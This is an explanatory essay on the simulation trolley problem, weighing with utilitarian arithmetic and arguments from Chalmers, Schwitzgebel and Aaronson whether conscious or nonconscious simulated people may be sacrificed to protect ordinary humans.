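# Sacrificing simulated beings to protect real humans: the utilitarian reckoning and the role of consciousness

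## What is being weighed when simulated beings are set against real ones?

The simulation trolley problem is a thought experiment about whether people who exist only inside a computer simulation matter morally as much as biological humans. In *Reality+* (2022), a book about virtual worlds, the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether it is acceptable to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human. His answer depends on whether the five are conscious.

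The problem adapts Philippa Foot's much older trolley problem. As The Ethics Centre's *Ethics Explainer* retells it, the driver of a runaway tram can let it run into five workers or divert it onto a track where it will kill one person. Nobody doubts that all six people count, and the difficulty is whether the driver may actively kill one of them. In Chalmers's version, five die so that one may live. Hardly anyone would recommend that trade if all six counted equally, so the puzzle comes from uncertainty about what the five are. The same comparison comes up outside trolley cases, including for harms short of death, whenever someone could spare an ordinary human by letting the harm fall on a simulated one.

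The word "real" is awkward here. The central thesis of Chalmers's *Reality+* is that virtual reality is genuine reality and that what happens in it really happens. If that is right, simulated people are real people, though made differently. "Ordinary human" is a safer term for a biological human outside the simulation in question. The definition refers to a particular simulation because Chalmers also argues that we cannot know that we are not in one ourselves.

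### Kinds of virtual being

In *Précis of Reality+*, Chalmers defines a virtual world as an interactive, computer-generated environment. People call all the human-looking figures in such worlds "virtual humans", though what underlies them can differ greatly.

Most simulated beings in existing video games are scripted characters. A shopkeeper who repeats a few lines and runs away when attacked shows humanlike behaviour, but nobody has simulated a humanlike mind to produce it. In the Future of Life Institute interview *David Chalmers on Reality+*, Chalmers says that very simple algorithms run these characters and that most people would think they aren't conscious, in which case it is okay to shoot them. He allows that most people might be wrong, but expects that any consciousness these characters had would be very simple.

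A developer can also use a language model, a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more text like it, to generate the shopkeeper's speech. The shopkeeper can then chat about the harvest or beg for his life. Such characters fit badly into either of the neighbouring categories, because they do far more than follow a script, but nobody built them by reproducing the workings of a human mind. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers lists potential obstacles to consciousness in the AI systems of 2023, including the lack of a body, a model of themselves and unified agency. He adds that systems with all the missing features could quite possibly be conscious.

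A simulated person is a humanlike being whose mind, if it has one, runs wholly on a computer. In the introduction to *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines such people with simulated brains and bodies, who are born, develop, age and die inside the simulation. One way to make a simulated person is brain emulation, which reproduces in fine detail how a human brain works. Chalmers argues that the result need only simulate a way that a human being might have been, rather than copy anyone perfectly, and that infinite precision is unnecessary because biological brains are themselves noisy. The five potential victims in the trolley problem are full-scale simulations of humans, so they count as simulated people, unlike the shopkeeper.

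An avatar, unlike a simulated being, is a virtual body that a biological person controls, perhaps through a headset. As Chalmers points out in the Future of Life Institute interview, the user's mind operates entirely outside the virtual world, much as Descartes thought the mind stood outside the physical one. If a virtual trolley destroys five avatars, the five people controlling them survive. They may have lost hours of work or be badly upset. These are real harms, and they count on the human side of the comparison because they happen to ordinary humans.

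All of these figures could look and sound alike on a screen, so appearance is a poor guide to what would be lost by destroying one.

### Consciousness, sentience, welfare and moral status

Four terms do most of the work in the debate, and everyday speech tends to run them together.

Chalmers uses "consciousness" to mean subjective experience, so there is something it is like to be a conscious creature. A person looking at a building has a visual experience of it, while a camera pointed at the same building presumably records the light without experiencing anything.

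Affective sentience is narrower than consciousness. It is the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as the pain of a toothache. Looking at a building may be a conscious experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant, so being conscious at a given moment does not guarantee feeling anything good or bad. Whether a being could be conscious for its whole life without such feelings is a further question. The word "sentience" on its own is ambiguous. Chalmers notes that writers use it for consciousness in general, for affective consciousness in particular, and sometimes for a mere sensitivity to stimuli that may involve no experience.

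Welfare, or well-being, is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. Philosophers distinguish it from the things that help bring it about. Happier Lives Institute's *The philosophy of wellbeing* (2025) gives wealth as an example of a good that is valuable only as a means to something else. Relief from chronic pain, by contrast, improves a patient's welfare directly. A being that has welfare is called a welfare subject. Dogs are welfare subjects on any ordinary view, but cups are not, because nothing can be good or bad for a cup.

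Something has moral status if it matters for its own sake in moral decisions. On the standard view that Chalmers reports, humans have full moral status, dogs have partial moral status and cups have none. A thing without moral status can still matter indirectly. The philosopher Declan Smithies holds that a forest matters morally only through its effects on beings that have moral status. Similarly, a scripted character could matter because deleting it would hurt a child who has grown fond of it.

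Chalmers finds it plausible that beings have moral status because they are welfare subjects, and reasonably plausible, though not obvious, that only conscious beings are welfare subjects. If both claims hold, a simulated person without consciousness has no welfare to lose and does not count in the comparison. The second claim is much more disputed.

### The utilitarian sum

Among moral theories, utilitarianism makes the trade look most like arithmetic. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook, defines it as the view that we should always promote overall well-being, and divides it into four elements.

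The textbook uses the name consequentialism for the view that outcomes decide whether an act is right. On this view, killing is wrong because of its consequences, and it is the right thing to do when it would bring about the best available result. The distinction between killing and letting die, which troubles many people in Foot's case, therefore does not matter in itself.

Under welfarism, only welfare counts in judging an outcome. The physical difference between the one human, made of cells, and the five simulated beings, made of computation, matters only if it affects how much welfare they have. The price of the computer and the scientific interest of the simulation likewise matter only through their effect on someone's welfare. Critics of welfarism hold that other things, such as equality or the natural environment, have value in themselves.

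Impartiality means that a given amount of welfare is equally valuable whoever has it. *Types of Utilitarianism* applies this across nationality, place, time and species. The textbook's list does not mention computers, but it is hard to see how the principle could make an exception for them. A simulated person whose life contains very little welfare could still have much less to lose than a human. Utilitarians therefore have little need for grades of moral status, because they count every being that can have welfare and weigh its interests by how much welfare is at stake.

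The remaining element, aggregationism, is the view that values add up, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. Some philosophers reject consequences of this view, such as the conclusion that preventing enough mild headaches would be better than saving a life.

With these pieces in place, the comparison can be written down. Let *s* be the welfare that each simulated person would lose by dying, and *h* the welfare that the human would lose. Let *a* stand for the net harm to third parties if the five die, and *b* for the net harm to third parties if the human dies. Killing the five gives the better outcome when

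5*s* + *a* < *h* + *b*.

In other cases, the numbers of beings on each side replace the five and the one. For harms short of death, *s* and *h* are the welfare those harms would take away.

Leave third parties out for a moment and suppose that the human would otherwise have had 40 more good years. If each simulated person would also have had 40 such years, killing them destroys 200 good years to save 40, and the sum is heavily against it. If each would have had only 5, the loss is 25 and the sum favours saving the human. The balance tips at 8 years each, a fifth of what the human stands to lose. If the simulated people are not welfare subjects at all, *s* is zero, and no number of them outweighs the human. (When nobody knows which of these cases obtains, utilitarians usually put expected welfare in place of *s*, weighting each possibility by its probability.)

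If the simulated people's future lives would contain more bad than good, *s* is negative, and their deaths count as a gain in the sum even if no one is saved. The same is true of ordinary humans, and this is a familiar reason to distrust the sum in both cases.

Effects on third parties can change the result. In the 25-against-40 case, an extra 15 good years' worth of harm to those whom the five leave behind would make the two sides equal. The simulated victims may have simulated parents and children, but if the victims have no welfare because of the kind of being they are, then relatives of the same kind have none either, and *a* includes only the effects on ordinary humans.

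Some side effects work through institutions and habits. In the standard example, the transplant case, a doctor could save four patients by killing one healthy person. *Reality+* gives the usual rule-based reply, that a hospital system which never kills healthy patients will work better and save many more people. Similarly, a general practice of sacrificing simulated people whenever it seemed useful might do far more damage than any single sacrifice, at least if simulated people have welfare. *Reality+* adds that this reply leaves a puzzle, because killings that nobody will ever find out about can still seem immoral when they save more lives.

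Utilitarians use such sums to explain what makes an act right, but they do not generally recommend working them out on the spot. According to *Types of Utilitarianism*, they almost universally advise following tried rules, such as the one against killing, because case-by-case calculation is error-prone. People can therefore do better by the utilitarian standard if they seldom calculate. Thought experiments remove this complication by stipulating the facts. Chalmers asks whether the killing is acceptable, but on the most common version of utilitarianism the best act is right and every other act is wrong. If the sum favours killing the five, a utilitarian of that kind has to say that sparing them would be wrong.

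### Three accounts of welfare

Nothing so far settles what *s* and *h* measure. Classical utilitarianism holds that welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. Heathwood (2014), in *Subjective theories of well-being*, treats this claim as a separate component of the theory, which a utilitarian can replace with another account of welfare. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* describes a standard division of such accounts into three families.

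Hedonism is the view that welfare consists of pleasant experiences minus unpleasant ones. On this view, death is bad for a simulated person to the extent that it cuts off a future with more pleasure than pain.

Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when the world really is as they want it to be, whether or not they ever find out.

Objective list theories hold that several things are good for a person, typically including knowledge, friendship and achievement as well as pleasure, even if the person does not want them.

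For most human lives, the choice among the three accounts makes little difference, because people tend to want friends and knowledge and to enjoy having them. In a simulated being, wanting such things, having them and enjoying them might not go together. Suppose someone deletes a simulated mathematician the day before she finishes a proof she has worked on for years. If she has a human range of feeling, she loses future enjoyment, her strongest desire goes unfulfilled, and she misses an achievement, so the deletion is bad for her on all three accounts. Now suppose she never feels anything good or bad. Hedonism then implies that she has lost nothing, while on the other two accounts she may have lost a great deal.

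Suppose finally that she is not conscious at all, though her program still pursues the proof and stores what it has established. The verdict under hedonism is the same. The other two accounts yield no clear verdict because, as Chalmers points out, desires and knowledge can apparently be unconscious, and it is not obvious why unconscious ones should not count towards welfare. He thinks that restricting desires and knowledge to conscious beings requires contestable assumptions about the mind. His own suggestion, which he calls speculative, is that consciousness is what makes satisfied desires and knowledge valuable for anyone. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* notes that if a thin kind of desire, one that does not depend on the capacity for consciousness, is enough for moral standing, then some existing AI systems may already have moral standing.

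The accounts can disagree even about a simulated person who is conscious and feels everything we feel. If a simulated man is happy among friends who are all scripted characters, a hedonist would count his happiness at full value, but a desire theorist would say his life is going worse than he thinks, because he wanted friends who cared about him and has none. Chalmers makes the same point in the Future of Life Institute interview with the example of a person whose partner is secretly unfaithful, and he argues that utilitarians can count satisfied desires as well as pleasure. On that view, how much the man would lose by dying depends partly on who else is in the simulation.

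## If simulated people are conscious, may they be sacrificed for ordinary humans?

In *Reality+*, Chalmers argues that it is not acceptable to kill five simulated people to save one ordinary human if everyone knows the five are conscious, with the full human range of feeling. He argues that a perfect simulation of a human brain would have the same sort of consciousness as the original, and that consciousness gives a being moral status. Simulated people of this kind therefore have the same moral status as we do. He adds that killing the five would be acceptable if they weren't conscious. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he concludes from the same reasoning that nobody should kill such beings for convenience, or carelessly create them and turn them off.

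Chalmers concedes that his answer can look unreasonable, because it lets a human die for the sake of a few computer processes. He replies by imagining that we are the ones in a simulation, and that our simulators can save one of their own by killing five of us. He thinks this would be wrong, whatever power the simulators have over us, and that it would also be wrong for us to do the same to conscious people in our own simulations.

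### How much the reversal proves

Chalmers gives at least roughly a 25% chance to the reversed case, in which we are the simulated people. In the interview, he bases this on a 50% or greater chance that humanlike conscious simulations are possible, and a more than 50% chance that many will exist if they are. On these estimates, anyone who holds that people outside simulations count for more must accept a fair chance of being among those who count for less. That is uncomfortable, but it doesn't show that the view is false.

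The reversal doesn't depend on our being neutral, because it tests whether one person applies the same rule from both positions. We may well be judging in our own cause when we object to someone killing five of us, and the simulators might find it just as obvious that their colleague comes first. But someone who would kill five simulated people for one human, and would protest if simulators did the same to her, is favoring her own side rather than applying a consistent view of what simulated people are worth.

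It gives weaker support to the claim that simulated lives have equal weight. Let *w* be the weight of a simulated life compared with an equally good life outside. If killing five simulated people to save one ordinary person is wrong because of the welfare it destroys, then 5*w* must exceed 1, so *w* must exceed 0.2. Someone who thought simulated lives counted for half could agree with Chalmers about both the original case and the reversed one.

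To argue that *w* is closer to 1, we would have to ask about more even ratios, such as killing eleven of us to save ten simulators. Most people would probably object to that as well. But they would also object if all twenty-one were ordinary humans, because they think killing is worse than letting die, so we learn little about *w* from their answer. A better test leaves out the killing. Suppose a simulator has time either to rescue eleven of us from a failing computer or to pull ten of her colleagues out of a fire. If she ought to rescue the eleven, *w* is above 10/11, or about 0.91. Intuitions are weaker here, since many people would allow her to favour her colleagues.

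Such partiality is a coherent reply to the argument. A person can hold that everybody, simulators included, may favour the people of their own world, without thinking that any world's people are worth more than another's. That person also accepts the reversed case. Utilitarians can't give this reply, because their theory counts a given amount of welfare equally whoever has it. Even for non-utilitarians, partiality probably doesn't justify sacrificing simulated people. A father may rescue his own child ahead of two strangers' children, but few people would let him kill five strangers' children to save his own.

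The reversal also relies on the two levels being alike. Our simulators might have lives so much richer than ours that one of their deaths destroys more welfare than five of ours. A utilitarian would then have to say that they may kill five of us to save one of their own. So the case for equal weight rests mostly on the earlier claim that the minds are of the same kind, and on the lack of any good reason to treat like minds differently. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) argue similarly that there could be artificially intelligent beings who differ from humans in no morally relevant respect, and that we would owe such beings similar consideration. Anyone who wants to give simulated people less weight then has to name a morally relevant difference.

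### What equal weight asks of a utilitarian

If each person, simulated or not, would lose the same amount by dying, and the effects on third parties are equal, a utilitarian only has to compare the number of deaths. A utilitarian may not sacrifice the five simulated people to save the one human, but may sacrifice one person of either kind to save five of the other.

Chalmers's answer does not commit him to either of these further verdicts. Someone who thinks it wrong to kill one human to save five others can say the same when some of the people are simulated, and the objection to using a person as a means also applies to research. Still, many people who agree that five should not die for one would probably be reluctant to kill a human to save five people inside a computer. Some of that reluctance may be the bias that the reversal exposes. Some may be doubt about whether the five are conscious,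 which is a good reason to hesitate in real life but is irrelevant when we assume that they are.

When the harm is less than death, the result depends much more on how we measure it. Suppose a hospital shares its power supply with a computer that runs a simulation. The staff can keep a patient alive only with a procedure that disrupts the computer and leaves 1,000 simulated people in pain for ten hours. The values that follow are invented.

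Suppose each simulated person loses 1 unit of welfare for every hour of pain. Over 10 hours, each loses 10 units, and all 1,000 together lose 10,000. The patient would gain 40 years of life, which at 16 waking hours a day is 16 × 365 × 40 = 233,600 hours. If an ordinary waking hour is worth 0.1 unit, the patient gains 23,360 units, more than twice what the simulated people lose. The losses would equal the gain with 2,336 simulated people, and with any more the procedure would do more harm than good.

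These values treat ten hours of pain as equal to 100 ordinary waking hours, or a little over six days of life. That might be too high for a bad headache, but it seems far too low for the pain of a serious burn, which many people would give up much more than a week of life to avoid. If severe pain counts ten times as much, each simulated person loses 100 units, equal to about nine weeks of waking life. The 1,000 simulated people then lose 100,000 units, and the procedure is clearly wrong. It would be justified only if it used no more than 233 simulated people.

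The table gives the largest number of simulated people who could suffer without their total loss exceeding the patient's gain. Discounting their losses because they are simulated would raise this limit.

| Weight given to simulated people's welfare | Pain at 1 unit an hour | Pain at 10 units an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 2,336 | 233 |
| One half | 4,672 | 467 |
| One tenth | 23,360 | 2,336 |

A tenfold mistake about how bad pain is would therefore matter as much as a tenfold mistake about moral weight. Philosophers argue a good deal about moral weight, but there is no agreed way to measure how bad pain is, even among ordinary humans.

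The same reasoning applies in reverse. Suppose one simulated person with 40 good years ahead will die unless 2,000 ordinary humans suffer the milder pain for ten hours. The humans would lose 20,000 units and the simulated person would gain 23,360, so a utilitarian who gives simulated and ordinary people equal weight has to let the humans suffer.

Someone could object to both verdicts by denying that harms to different people can be added together. Each person in pain faces a much smaller loss than 40 years of life, so on a view that compares people one at a time, the person who would die has the strongest claim, however many others suffer. This view favors whoever would lose the most, so it doesn't generally favor ordinary humans over simulated people.

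### Living outside the simulation, and living longer

In *Reality+*, Chalmers considers two possible reasons for giving simulated people less moral weight even if they are conscious. One is that ordinary humans live in the top-level universe, which is not itself simulated. He finds this somewhat implausible, and asks why killing us should be more acceptable just because we turn out not to live there. For a utilitarian, a person's level matters only if it affects someone's welfare, and if the experience is the same, a toothache hurts as much in a simulation as outside one.

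The level at which someone lives can still matter indirectly. A simulation runs on a computer that needs power and repairs from the world containing it. If that world perishes, everyone in the simulation dies too, but the outer world can survive the end of a simulation. Millions of simulated lives may depend on an engineer who keeps the machines running, which can be a strong reason to save her first. People give the same kind of reason for saving a surgeon in a disaster, and it favours the rest of us only to the extent that simulated people depend on us.

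Schwitzgebel and Garza reject the argument that we may end simulated people's lives when we need to because they owe us their existence. They hold that having created such beings would not appreciably reduce our duties to them, and would probably add some that we don't ordinarily owe to others. The comparison with parents supports this view, since parents also create people who would otherwise never have lived, and few people think this entitles them to kill their children.

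Chalmers's other ground is that brief simulations might count for less because they don't last as long. Schwitzgebel (2024) describes two virtual realities. One contains the whole observable universe and lasts for billions of years. The other contains only you and your immediate surroundings, and it began five minutes ago and will end in another five. If somebody deletes you now in the small one, you lose five minutes, which a utilitarian would count as a much smaller loss than 40 years. But the same is true of an ordinary human who is certain to die in five minutes, and we don't conclude that she has a lower moral status or that her pain in the meantime counts for less.

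How much the simulated people lose also depends on why the simulation will end. If the computer is about to fail and nobody can prevent it, they may lose only five minutes. If the operator has scheduled the simulation to stop but could let it run for another 40 years, five minutes understates the loss. A kidnapper who plans to kill his hostage at noon can't defend killing her at 11:55 by saying she had little time left. Utilitarians compare all the outcomes the person choosing could bring about, including the one where the schedule is cancelled. If they ignored that option, simulators could make any sacrifice seem small by first deciding to end the victims' lives soon.

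On a desire theory of welfare, even an unavoidable end after ten minutes may be worse for a simulated person than the brevity of the life suggests. The person in the small simulation has apparent memories of a long past and plans for next year. All those plans will fail, but they would fail even if the simulation ran its full ten minutes, so deleting the person early adds little harm.

### Is deletion death or a pause?

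Backups are a better reason for treating simulated people differently, because they can change how much a person loses. A computer can stop a simulated person, store her exact state and restart her later. If that happens, she loses contact with others for a while, and they may miss her, but she experiences no gap. If nobody ever restarts her, she has no more experiences, and her welfare from then on is the same as if she had died.

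Most backups would be out of date by the time they were needed. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, the philosopher Schwitzgebel imagines Shriya, a conscious AI person who has a robot body and makes a backup once a year. She is destroyed in a parachuting accident in August, and a week later a new Shriya arrives, restored from a backup made in March. She feels as though she fell asleep in March and woke in August, and she has to retake her knitting course. Schwitzgebel then considers older backups. If the backup were ten years old, a 25-year-old would replace a 35-year-old, and if it dated from when Shriya was five, the accident would be much more like an ordinary death. He suggests that death may therefore be a matter of degree.

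The accounts of welfare differ over what Shriya loses in the five-month case. For a hedonist, the pleasures of those months were good for her when she had them, and the accident doesn't undo them. She is worse off only if she will enjoy less from now on, and her future enjoyment may be almost unchanged. On the other accounts, she may have lost more, such as a friendship she doesn't remember making or a skill she had worked hard to learn.

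Even if simulated people have the same moral status as humans, backups can overturn Chalmers's verdict on sacrificing five of them to save one human. Suppose that all six have 40 good years left, that the human has no backup, and that each simulated person has a 90% chance of being restored from one. Ignoring the months missing from the backups, each simulated person who is killed loses an expected 4 years. Killing all five therefore means an expected loss of 20 years, compared with 40 if the human dies. The two losses are equal when the chance of restoration is 80%. Chalmers's case doesn't mention backups, and his answer seems right for people who have none.

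The probability of restoring someone from a backup must account for the chance that the file is corrupt, the operator goes bankrupt, or nobody bothers to restore them. If five people's backups are on the same disk, they are likely to fail together, but this doesn't change the expected number of deaths.

Schwitzgebel describes a similar choice in which firefighters can rescue either two ordinary humans or Shriya and a friend, who both have backups from seven months ago. He thinks the firefighters should probably save the humans, but leaves open what they should do if the backups are ten years old or date from childhood. He also points out that always giving priority to people who can't be restored would make irrecoverability a source of privilege and leave AI persons without fully equal rights. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) warn more generally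 that current human norms would not always be appropriate for digital minds, since their natures may differ from ours in important ways. The norm against killing is a plausible example, because it developed among beings that can't be restarted.

A backup does not reduce the pain a simulated person feels. If the 1,000 people in the hospital example all have perfect backups, and the operator afterwards resets them to the moment before the pain began, they are spared the bad memories and any lasting trauma. But they still suffered for ten hours each, so the 10,000 units remain in the sum.

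Instead of restoring the five, an operator might replace them with five new people whose lives are equally good. If only total welfare matters, the new lives seem to make up for the old ones. The same reasoning would permit someone to kill an adult painlessly and secretly, so long as this caused a new and equally happy person to exist, and many philosophers count this as an objection to judging acts by total welfare alone. Unlike ordinary people, simulated people may be replaceable quickly and with few resources.

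The ease of creating simulated people matters less than it seems to. If the computer has room for ten people, the operator can start five new ones and keep the five old ones. Creating the new people then doesn't compensate for killing the old ones, because the operator could have created them without killing anyone. Replacement can compensate for the deaths only when the new people need the space that the old ones occupy. Even then, the five who die lose the rest of their lives. A utilitarian who finds that total well-being is unchanged may say that this loss doesn't matter, but the same reasoning would apply to ordinary people.

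### Aaronson's argument from irreplaceable loss

The theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggests, more radically, that minds people can copy and rewind may differ in moral status from those they can't. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), he imagines a critic asking whether he would "murder" an emulated brain by deleting its file. He answers with a principle against irreversibly destroying knowledge, thoughts, perspectives and ideas, except possibly by their owner. The loss is worse when the thing was valuable, took a long time to make or would be hard to replace. Deleting the only copy of an emulated person would therefore be like murdering a human, and Aaronson thinks the law should treat it as murder. But if other copies exist, anyone can restore the deleted one, so the deletion is at worst like damaging property.

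Whether ordinary humans differ from emulations in this respect partly depends on physics. Quantum mechanics rules out perfectly copying an unknown quantum state, a result called the no-cloning theorem. If the firing of neurons and the connections between them determine who a person is, the theorem is irrelevant, because that information is classical and easy to copy. If the molecular details matter too, backing up a human may be impossible. Aaronson treats this as an open question, and his principle would give humans a special place only if the molecular details matter.

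Aaronson returned to the idea in a 2024 talk, *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, where he suggests teaching AI systems to value intelligent beings that nobody can copy or back up, because "they only get one chance". In reply to a reader, he says his best candidate for what has value is intelligent behaviour that is hard to separate from physical uncopyability. An ordinary digital mind that took some random input from a quantum device would not qualify, because it would behave basically the same with the device unplugged.

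Aaronson considers it a great advantage of the 2013 principle that it doesn't refer to anyone's experience, so we can apply it without knowing whether emulations are conscious. When we do know, leaving experience out looks like a defect. One online critic imagined a universe of two isolated computers, each containing one simulated person. The first person can blow up the other's computer in return for a small reward. She has never had access to anything the other knows, so she loses nothing in the explosion, and there is no wider society to lose anything either. If murder is wrong because it deprives the rest of society of a unique store of knowledge, she does nothing wrong by accepting. Yet the killing seems plainly wrong if the other person is conscious and has a good life ahead.

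Pain raises the same difficulty, because torturing someone who has several backups need not destroy any knowledge and may even add some. Aaronson surely doesn't approve of torture, but the objection to it has to rest on something other than his principle. On its own, the principle also makes killing a baby much less bad than killing an adult, since a baby has had little time to form thoughts or perspectives.

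Chalmers's reversal also applies here. Suppose you learned that someone had secretly made a perfect recording of your brain last night. The recording would be some comfort if you had an accident, but it is hard to believe that killing you today would then be only property damage, especially if the killer never intended to use the recording.

The argument holds only in its claim that destroying someone permanently is worse than destroying someone who will be restored next week, which a utilitarian can already accept. Permanent destruction is worse because more is lost, so this difference can favor humans without giving them a higher status. If two copies of a person have diverged and each has a future of their own, deleting one destroys a future even though the other remains. Copies that are still identical are harder to count, and that problem belongs with the question of numbers.

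### Families and institutions

A conscious simulated person's death can harm others as much as an ordinary human's, because simulated people can also have families and jobs. If the five have simulated parents and children who will grieve, that grief counts exactly as a human family's would. A simulated person alone in a test environment may leave nobody behind, but the same may be true of a human hermit.

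Simulators have some unusual ways to limit the harm. They could delete a whole simulation at once so that nobody inside is left to mourn, but this prevents grief only by causing more deaths. They could also edit the survivors' memories so that nobody remembers the dead, though this would not help the people who died. On a hedonist view, the editing might cancel most of the harm to the survivors, but on a desire theory it would not, because parents want their daughter to live, and that desire goes unfulfilled whether or not they remember having it.

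The effects of a general policy could be larger. If simulated people knew that ordinary humans would sacrifice them in every emergency, many would live in fear and they would have little reason to cooperate with the people outside. Chalmers expects the path to legal rights for simulated beings to be long and complicated, with a good deal of resistance. Until they have those rights, killing a human would probably cause more public outrage and legal trouble than deleting a simulated person, and a utilitarian has to count any suffering that results. But this reason is awkward to rely on, because it treats people's low regard for the victims as a reason to sacrifice them, and the same calculation would have favoured harming any despised minority in the past.

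### A simulated Earth and the world above

In an online thought experiment, the simulated people make the decision. It appeared in the comments on *Ethical zombies*, a draft post on the forum LessWrong that argues for another discount. The post begins with Alice, who cares only about eating cake. A perfectly truthful superintelligence named Omega offers her a coin toss in which she gets three cakes if she wins and loses one if she doesn't. She accepts. The next day Omega offers to simulate her once and give the cakes to the simulated Alice. She can't tell which of the two she will be, so she treats this offer like the coin toss.

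By the same reasoning, the post concludes that simulating someone a billion times and switching off one simulation is equivalent to exposing that person to a one-in-a-billion risk of death. People accept greater risks all the time. If someone simulated a whole society often enough and then turned one simulation into a torture chamber, its inhabitants would be conscious but would hardly matter. The post calls them "e-zombies", short for ethical zombies, and its author is openly unhappy with the conclusion.

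As a commenter pointed out, adding one more pleasant world to a vast number of pleasant worlds is clearly better than adding a world of torture, and the number already there shouldn't affect that choice. A one-in-a-billion risk will almost certainly harm nobody, whereas somebody is certain to suffer in the world of torture. The low odds of being that victim may comfort a person who doesn't yet know which simulation she is in, but they don't reduce the total suffering.

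In the simulated Earth case, the people of an Earth much like ours have excellent evidence that they live in a simulation. One of them then learns from a gold tablet that Omega has threatened the world above, where the simulation is running. If this person destroys the simulated Earth, the world above will be safe, and its people will notice only that one copy of an obsolete program has crashed. If the person refuses, Omega will roll a fair die and, on a three or higher, destroy the world above and every simulation in it, including the simulated Earth.

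The chance of disaster after a refusal is four in six, or two thirds. Suppose that each world contains eight billion people with equally good lives, and that the world above is running no other simulations. Destroying the simulated Earth would certainly kill eight billion people. Refusing would expose 16 billion people to a two-thirds risk of death, an expected loss of about 10.7 billion lives. A utilitarian resident should therefore destroy her own world, even if she believes that simulated people count as much as anyone else. If only four billion people lived in the world above, the expected losses would be equal. Any other inhabited simulations run by that world would strengthen the case for destruction.

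One respondent in the discussion proposed a different rule, that the simulated Earth should be sacrificed if half the value of the world above exceeds the simulated Earth's value. He had misread the odds as even, and soon admitted it. The rule also leaves out the loss of the simulated Earth, which perishes in the bad outcome anyway. At the true odds, and with that loss included, the simulated Earth should survive only if it is worth more than twice as much as everything else at risk. The respondent added that he might not go through with the right choice, much as he might not kill himself to save ten strangers.

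The commenter who invented the case rejected consequentialism, and so avoided weighing the numbers. He held himself responsible for his own actions, not for Omega's. He also said he would privilege the simulation he lived in above all others, and expected the residents of every other simulation to do the same. This is the partial view described earlier, and it explains why a resident might refuse. It also gives her little ground for complaint if the people above switch off her world to protect their own.

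The residents also have a more practical reason to refuse. They know that they can destroy their world, but their only evidence of a threat to the world above is the message on the tablet. If the message is false, they would be killing eight billion people for nothing. With two equal worlds and no other simulations, the expected loss from refusing is two thirds of 16 billion multiplied by the probability that the message is true. This exceeds the eight billion they would kill only when that probability is greater than 75%. If the world above held ten times as many people, the threshold would fall to about 14%.

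## If simulated beings are not conscious, is anything lost by sacrificing them?

Suppose the five simulated people have no experiences, though they work, joke and beg for their lives as conscious people would. Philosophers call such beings zombies. Chalmers uses the word for a nonconscious being that physically duplicates a human, for one that only functions or behaves like a human, or for any nonconscious system as close to an ordinary human as possible. A simulated person runs on a computer, so it could be a zombie only in the looser senses.

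Chalmers doesn't expect good brain emulations to be zombies, but in 80,000 Hours' *David Chalmers on the nature and ethics of consciousness*, an interview he gave while writing *Reality+*, he notes that some people think consciousness requires biology. If they are right, every simulated person is a zombie, and the main question is whether a zombie has anything to lose.

### One human, five zombies and a chicken

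In *Do simulated lives matter?*, a chapter of *Reality+*, Chalmers imagines that you are driving a runaway trolley that will kill one conscious human unless you switch tracks and kill five zombies instead. His later paper, *Sentience and Moral Status*, also describes choices between one human and one zombie, and between one conscious chicken and a whole planet of humanlike zombies. In every version, we have to ignore any use the zombies might be to others.

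Suppose a human life has weight 1, a zombie's life has weight *z*, and the weights of separate lives can be added together. The table shows what each answer suggests.

| Choice | Answer | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| One human or five zombies | Save the human | *z* is below 0.2, so zombies lack full moral status |
| One human or five zombies | Save the zombies | *z* is above 0.2, so zombies matter a good deal |
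| One human or one zombie | Save the human | *z* is below 1, so consciousness counts for something |
| One human or one zombie | Either is as good | *z* is 1, so consciousness adds nothing |
| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Save the chicken | *z* is zero or very nearly zero |
| One chicken or a planet of zombies | Save the zombies | *z* is above zero, so zombies have at least partial moral status |

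Someone who saves the human in the five-to-one trolley case might think that zombies count for nothing or only that they count for little. The choice between a chicken and a planet of zombies separates these views. If a chicken's life is worth a thousandth of a human's and the planet holds eight billion zombies, anyone who saves the chicken must put *z* below one eight-trillionth, which is zero for practical purposes.

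Saving the planet proves less, because a person could do so while giving a zombie's life only one seven-trillionth the weight of a human's, which is too little to affect any choice we are likely to face. A person might also save the planet for its languages, music and cities, without thinking that any single zombie matters. A utilitarian who counts only welfare has to ignore that motive, but it would be hard to keep it from influencing anyone's intuitions.

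Chalmers judges strongly that we should save the human when one zombie is on the other track, and somewhat less strongly when there are five. He finds his intuitions about the chicken quite unclear.

His evidence about other people is informal. In the 80,000 Hours interview he says that "many, many people" would rather kill the five zombies than the human. In the later paper he calls this answer common but not universal, and says that people are widely divided over the chicken. He gives no numbers in either, and doesn't say how he chose the people or worded the choice. Many of them presumably came from his own audiences (in the paper he thanks listeners at well over a dozen universities), and people who attend lectures on consciousness may be unusually inclined to think it matters.

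There is also some doubt about what the answers measure. A person who refuses to kill the zombies may have failed to believe that they feel nothing. A person who kills them readily may be thinking of films, where heroes are expected to kill zombies. Robert Wiblin, one of the interviewers, suspects that the word "zombie" makes us picture objects, and that we would hesitate if we pictured agents with plans. He doubts that philosophers can separate such influences by consulting intuitions, and Chalmers agrees that nobody should take his own remarks in the interview too seriously as a positive theory. These reports show that others share Chalmers's judgement about the five, but not how common it is. They don't support the stronger claim that zombies count for nothing, because people disagree about that.

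### How Chalmers's position changed

In the book, Chalmers argued that only conscious beings have moral status. *Do simulated lives matter?* allows that an ant, if minimally conscious, would count, though perhaps for very little. But he wrote that with a zombie, "there is arguably no one home to mistreat".

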